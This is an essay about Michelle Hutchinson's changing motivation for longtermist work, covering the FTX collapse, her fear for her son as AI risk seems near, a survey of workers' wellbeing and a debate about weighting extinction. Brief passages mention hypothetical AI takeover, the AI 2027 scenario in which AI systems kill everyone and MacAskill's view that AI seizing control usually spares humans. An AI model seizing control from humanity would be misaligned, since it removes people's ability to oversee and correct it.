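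One reader of Woods's post sensed suspicious convergence in it too, especially in the idea that people no longer have to choose a cause. Another replied that Woods was describing motivation, not arguing about priorities. That defence is fair as long as people first choose the work for other reasons.

Her remaining reason is that AI could kill or save her and the people she loves, so self-interest and altruism align. Wiblin similarly told Hutchinson on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he sometimes worries he will die in one of these disasters. He conceded that working to prevent them makes no sense selfishly, since a selfish person would spend the money on himself rather than work for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving civilisation. The fear only makes the danger feel real to him. Habiba Islam, another of the organisation's advisers, added that personal danger is a poor guide to the biggest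 global problems, and that she was much more likely to die in a road accident.

Wiblin's main motive is more cheerful. He finds longtermism motivating from the start and compares a larger future to a wonderful party with twice as many guests. People seem to differ in what motivates them. In *motivational resources for longtermists*, a Forum user says that thoughts of utopia move them while threats move a friend, and doubts that either way is better. Hutchinson is motivated somewhat by the thought of flourishing future lives, but more by the injustice that future people depend entirely on us and can't influence what we do. For hard days, she keeps a colleague's note about the importance of helping those who can't help themselves.

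Fear for her family motivates Hutchinson less well. She told Wiblin that the thought of her own death did not trouble her terribly, but the thought of her husband or son dying did. She said that wanting her son to live a long life gave her some motivation. She avoided dwelling on disasters that could come fairly soon because she thought it could easily make her too anxious to work.

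## How her account changed as AI risk came to seem near

The first serious strain on Hutchinson's motivation after the essay came from the community she relied on. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and many customers lost deposits they had thought were safe. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Later that month Hutchinson posted *Some feelings, and what's keeping me going*.

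She felt panic about her own responsibilities and anger at how little she could do. Quarrels hurt more than usual because caring relationships were normally her refuge. The worst part was thinking about everyone the lost FTX donations would have helped. They included farm animals and people not yet born, but she felt the loss as about $10 billion that would have saved infants from malaria. She knew the figure was only in her mind, since she had no idea how much FTX could ever have given honestly. She tried not to think about it, because it made her cry and the more she cried, the less she helped. Being around people she trusted probably did the most to keep her going.

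In *Why I love effective altruism*, Hutchinson (2023) wrote that her reasons all came down to the people. As a student she had decided she was a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much wellbeing they produce, but she gave away very little because nobody around her seemed to give more. Her idea of a reasonable amount changed once she knew people who typically gave 10% of their income instead of 3%. The people around her therefore helped her make and keep her pledge, as well as lifting her mood. But people who take their standards from friends can also pick up their friends' mistakes, and Hutchinson herself had believed that FTX would have honest money to give.

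A year later, in *On being an EA for decades*, Hutchinson (2024) revisited an email thread from February 2012 in which about ten friends pretended they had left the movement and explained why. Her 11 reasons included a better-paid job, children she couldn't bear to leave after maternity leave, and a coma brought on by public speaking. Another was that her colleagues would decide she wasn't a nice enough person for the job after finding out she worked mostly to avoid letting them down, a motive she was recommending to readers by 2021.

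Almost everyone on the thread was still devoting their time to helping others. This is better evidence than testimony from current members, because a thread from 2012 also includes anyone who later left. But ten people is a very small sample, and two of them, MacAskill and Toby Ord, had helped found the movement. Ordinary Giving What We Can pledgers drop out much faster. Hutchinson also credits luck, a husband who agrees with her choices, and better pay than her first salary offer from Giving What We Can, which was £15,000 a year.

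### Fear for her son

None of these earlier posts discussed AI risk. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, from March 2026, Hutchinson writes that many people in her community think there is a real chance that humanity will be wiped out in the next decade or two. They talk about probabilities but seldom about their feelings, partly because they fear sounding crazy if they feel a lot and callous if they don't. She keeps quiet mainly out of horror. She hadn't thought the silence did any harm until someone told her how unnatural it can feel, and she hoped that describing a range of reactions would make readers feel less alone with theirs.

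One person Hutchinson knows had a couple of months of low mood and depression when AI progressed faster than they expected. A friend compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge. Mostly he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but sometimes he looks down and is overwhelmed by vertigo. Someone else finds ordinary decisions hard because they can no longer picture what raising a child will involve as the child grows up. Some people feel isolated because nobody around them takes the danger seriously, while others sympathise with both sides and feel they belong to neither. A friend who expects the worst to happen soon stays calm by telling herself "we will win". Hutchinson adds that some people may not feel strongly at all, which doesn't surprise her because it is hard to grasp something one has never experienced. She chose these cases to show variety, so they don't show how common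 each reaction is.

Hutchinson recognises the glass bridge in herself. She is grateful for AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. Reading it made her cry. The thought of a century's changes happening in one year terrifies her, but much less than the thought that her son, who was four in early 2024, might not reach adulthood. She was badly shaken when a friend's spouse turned out to have a condition with a 1% chance of being fatal, and she isn't confident that humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI is as high as 99%.

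In 2021 Hutchinson found the work hard because she couldn't picture the people she was working for. Now her son is one of the people in danger, and she has no trouble feeling the threat. But her feelings still don't match her reasons. She thinks AI risk is bad because value could be lost across the universe for trillions of years, while her feelings are very often about her son.

Concern for the far future and fear for one's child can lead people to prioritize different work. Suppose one disaster would kill everybody, and another would kill 99% of people and leave the rest to rebuild. The first is enormously worse for the far future, but the two are almost equally bad for a parent who wants her child to live. Fear for a child also gives no reason to prevent a dictatorship that begins after the child has lived a full life.

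When the fear gets too strong, she remembers that her son is a happy child and that it is good he has been alive at all. A friend also pointed out that AI will extend his life in expectation, because it could extend it so much if things go well. Invented numbers show how this can be true. Suppose that without advanced AI he would live another 75 years, and that with it he has a 20% chance of dying very soon and an 80% chance of living another 150 years. His expected remaining life with AI is then

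0.8 × 150 = 120 years,

which is 45 years more than without it, even though he has a one in five chance of dying as a child.

Hutchinson finds the thought surprisingly reassuring, although in 2021 expected value had not eased her worry about gambling. One difference is that her son would probably win this bet. But the reassurance depends on odds nobody knows, and he would still bear the risk without having agreed to it.

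Hutchinson sometimes feels that she ought to face both the future and her feelings about it, but she worries that she will break if she looks too hard at the possibility of her son's death. She answers that her duties to the world are "about helping improve it, not feeling its sadness". She compares the danger to the sun, whose brightness people should measure with instruments rather than by staring at it. So she keeps trying to understand how the future might go and how likely each outcome is, but lets herself look away from the grief.

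### Replies, and a survey of people doing similar work

One reader who replied has a two-year-old son and lectures on global catastrophes, so he thinks about the same possibility every day, but it doesn't bother him much. His son once faced worse odds in neonatal intensive care and is now healthy, and he believes the boy is more likely than not to reach old age. He also sees no need to worry about a risk, whether or not he can do something about it. The logic is sound, but he says it took him many years to stop worrying, so it may not help someone who is frightened now. Another reader often felt isolated and hopeless, and took comfort from seeing how others cope. A third recommended talking to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, about the feeling of doom, and someone answered that such a model's replies depend heavily on how the user frames the question.

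The most practical reply called for a funded therapy or counselling service for people working on existential risk from AI. Its author thought this should be easy to fund, because many large organisations in the field already give each employee a generous wellbeing budget. A clinician has since started something similar. *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (Ramaiz, 2026) announced free online classes for licensed therapists and a public directory of those who complete them, so that clients don't have to spend their first sessions explaining their jobs. The directory makes it easier to find a suitable therapist, but someone still has to pay for the sessions.

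The closest thing to a survey of AI safety workers' wellbeing also covers people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, reports answers from about 80 people. Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, ran the survey with his team for an episode of the podcast that Hutchinson's team produces. Respondents were given a list of problems and ticked the ones they had experienced. According to the transcript from 80,000 Hours, between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and most were aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in the field.

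| Problem | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (feeling like a fraud in one's job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The median respondent ticked six problems. Of all respondents, 52% said that such problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

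Each percentage could be off by about 11 points either way even if the 80 respondents were a random sample, which they probably weren't. People who struggle have more reason to fill in such a survey, while those who struggled most may already have left the field. The survey also had no comparison group, so the strain may be no worse than in other demanding jobs, and the published results don't separate AI safety from the other causes. Still, the most common problems are about work, and fear of death is the least common. Hutchinson's old guilt about whether to work at weekends seems more typical of these respondents than dread of the end of the world.

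The evidence on AI safety workers in particular is anecdotal. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental difficulties, according to a Korean summary of the story by 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*.

### Asking whether extinction should come first

Two months after writing about her son, Hutchinson questioned the priority she had given to extinction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), she observed that longtermists were paying more attention to other dangers from AI, such as a few people using it to seize extreme power. This puzzled her because extinction is a clear case of lock-in, while the effects of most actions fade over time. She found some good reasons for the shift. AI systems understand human wishes better than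 seemed likely ten years ago, and the US government is less able to handle advanced AI than people might have expected. She also looked for bad reasons, such as an unconscious incentive to stress a danger that more people find plausible.

MacAskill replied that AI safety is mostly about who will guide the future, because in most cases where AI takes control from humanity, the human species survives, and in nearly all takeover cases AI spreads to the stars. He put the chance of an event before 2100 that would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at under 1%, and the chance of one that would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation at over 50%. These are personal judgements, and another commenter thought there were compelling arguments that a takeover would most likely end in extinction. MacAskill expected humans to survive because an AI could keep some of them alive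 using almost no resources. Their survival may matter a great deal for the far future, but the survivors might not include any particular child.

In the post, Hutchinson was inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more weight than she used to, and was nervous that this was partly because other people were doing so. She did not list fear for her son as a possible influence, though it would have the opposite effect, leading her to give more weight to risks that could kill him.

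### What became of the seven methods

Of the things that have kept Hutchinson motivated, the company of other people has lasted best. In 2026 she relies on those around her to remind her that she doesn't have to feel all the world's sadness. Her colleagues and her pledge still mattered to her in the 2023 and 2024 posts, but she doesn't credit either with helping her cope with the fear of AI.

She also still tests her beliefs by argument. In the May post she raised her doubts on a public forum, where strangers as well as friends could answer, although most of them share many of her assumptions. She remains sure that future people matter. In a reply to a commenter, she said that "longtermist" suits her better than "effective altruist" because it describes what she values, while "effective altruist" implies that she is altruistic and good at it.

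Her first method, expecting the most pressing work to feel less urgent, no longer applies, because AI risk now feels very urgent. By the same reasoning, AI risk should also be less neglected, and in May she said that extra work on alignment might be less useful than before because more people are working on it. MacAskill estimated that AI safety gets perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from these communities as preventing people from using AI to seize extreme power.

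Picturing the harm vividly used to motivate Hutchinson by making a remote danger feel real. Now the danger feels real without that, and imagining it too much could leave her unable to work. This change began before 2026, since she was already avoiding thoughts of near-term disasters in early 2022. She still values concrete scenarios like AI 2027, but now for planning rather than motivation.

Hutchinson's explicit advice that people may look away is new, although she had done much the same herself after FTX. It fits Greenberg's view that fear prepares people for short bursts of action, not years of work. He asks people to imagine a dial that sets how afraid they are, and Rodriguez decided to turn hers far down, though not to zero. But someone who avoids the grief may start to avoid the evidence too, because bad news brings both. Hutchinson guards against this by continuing to estimate how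 likely the bad outcomes are.

Avoidance can also prolong a fear. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Greenberg describes a friend who is terrified of flying and flies only when the forecast is perfect, so he never learns that flying is safe in other weather. Hutchinson's case is different because facing her fear could not teach her that her son is safe. She admits she can't tell whether her worry about looking too closely is realistic or paranoid.
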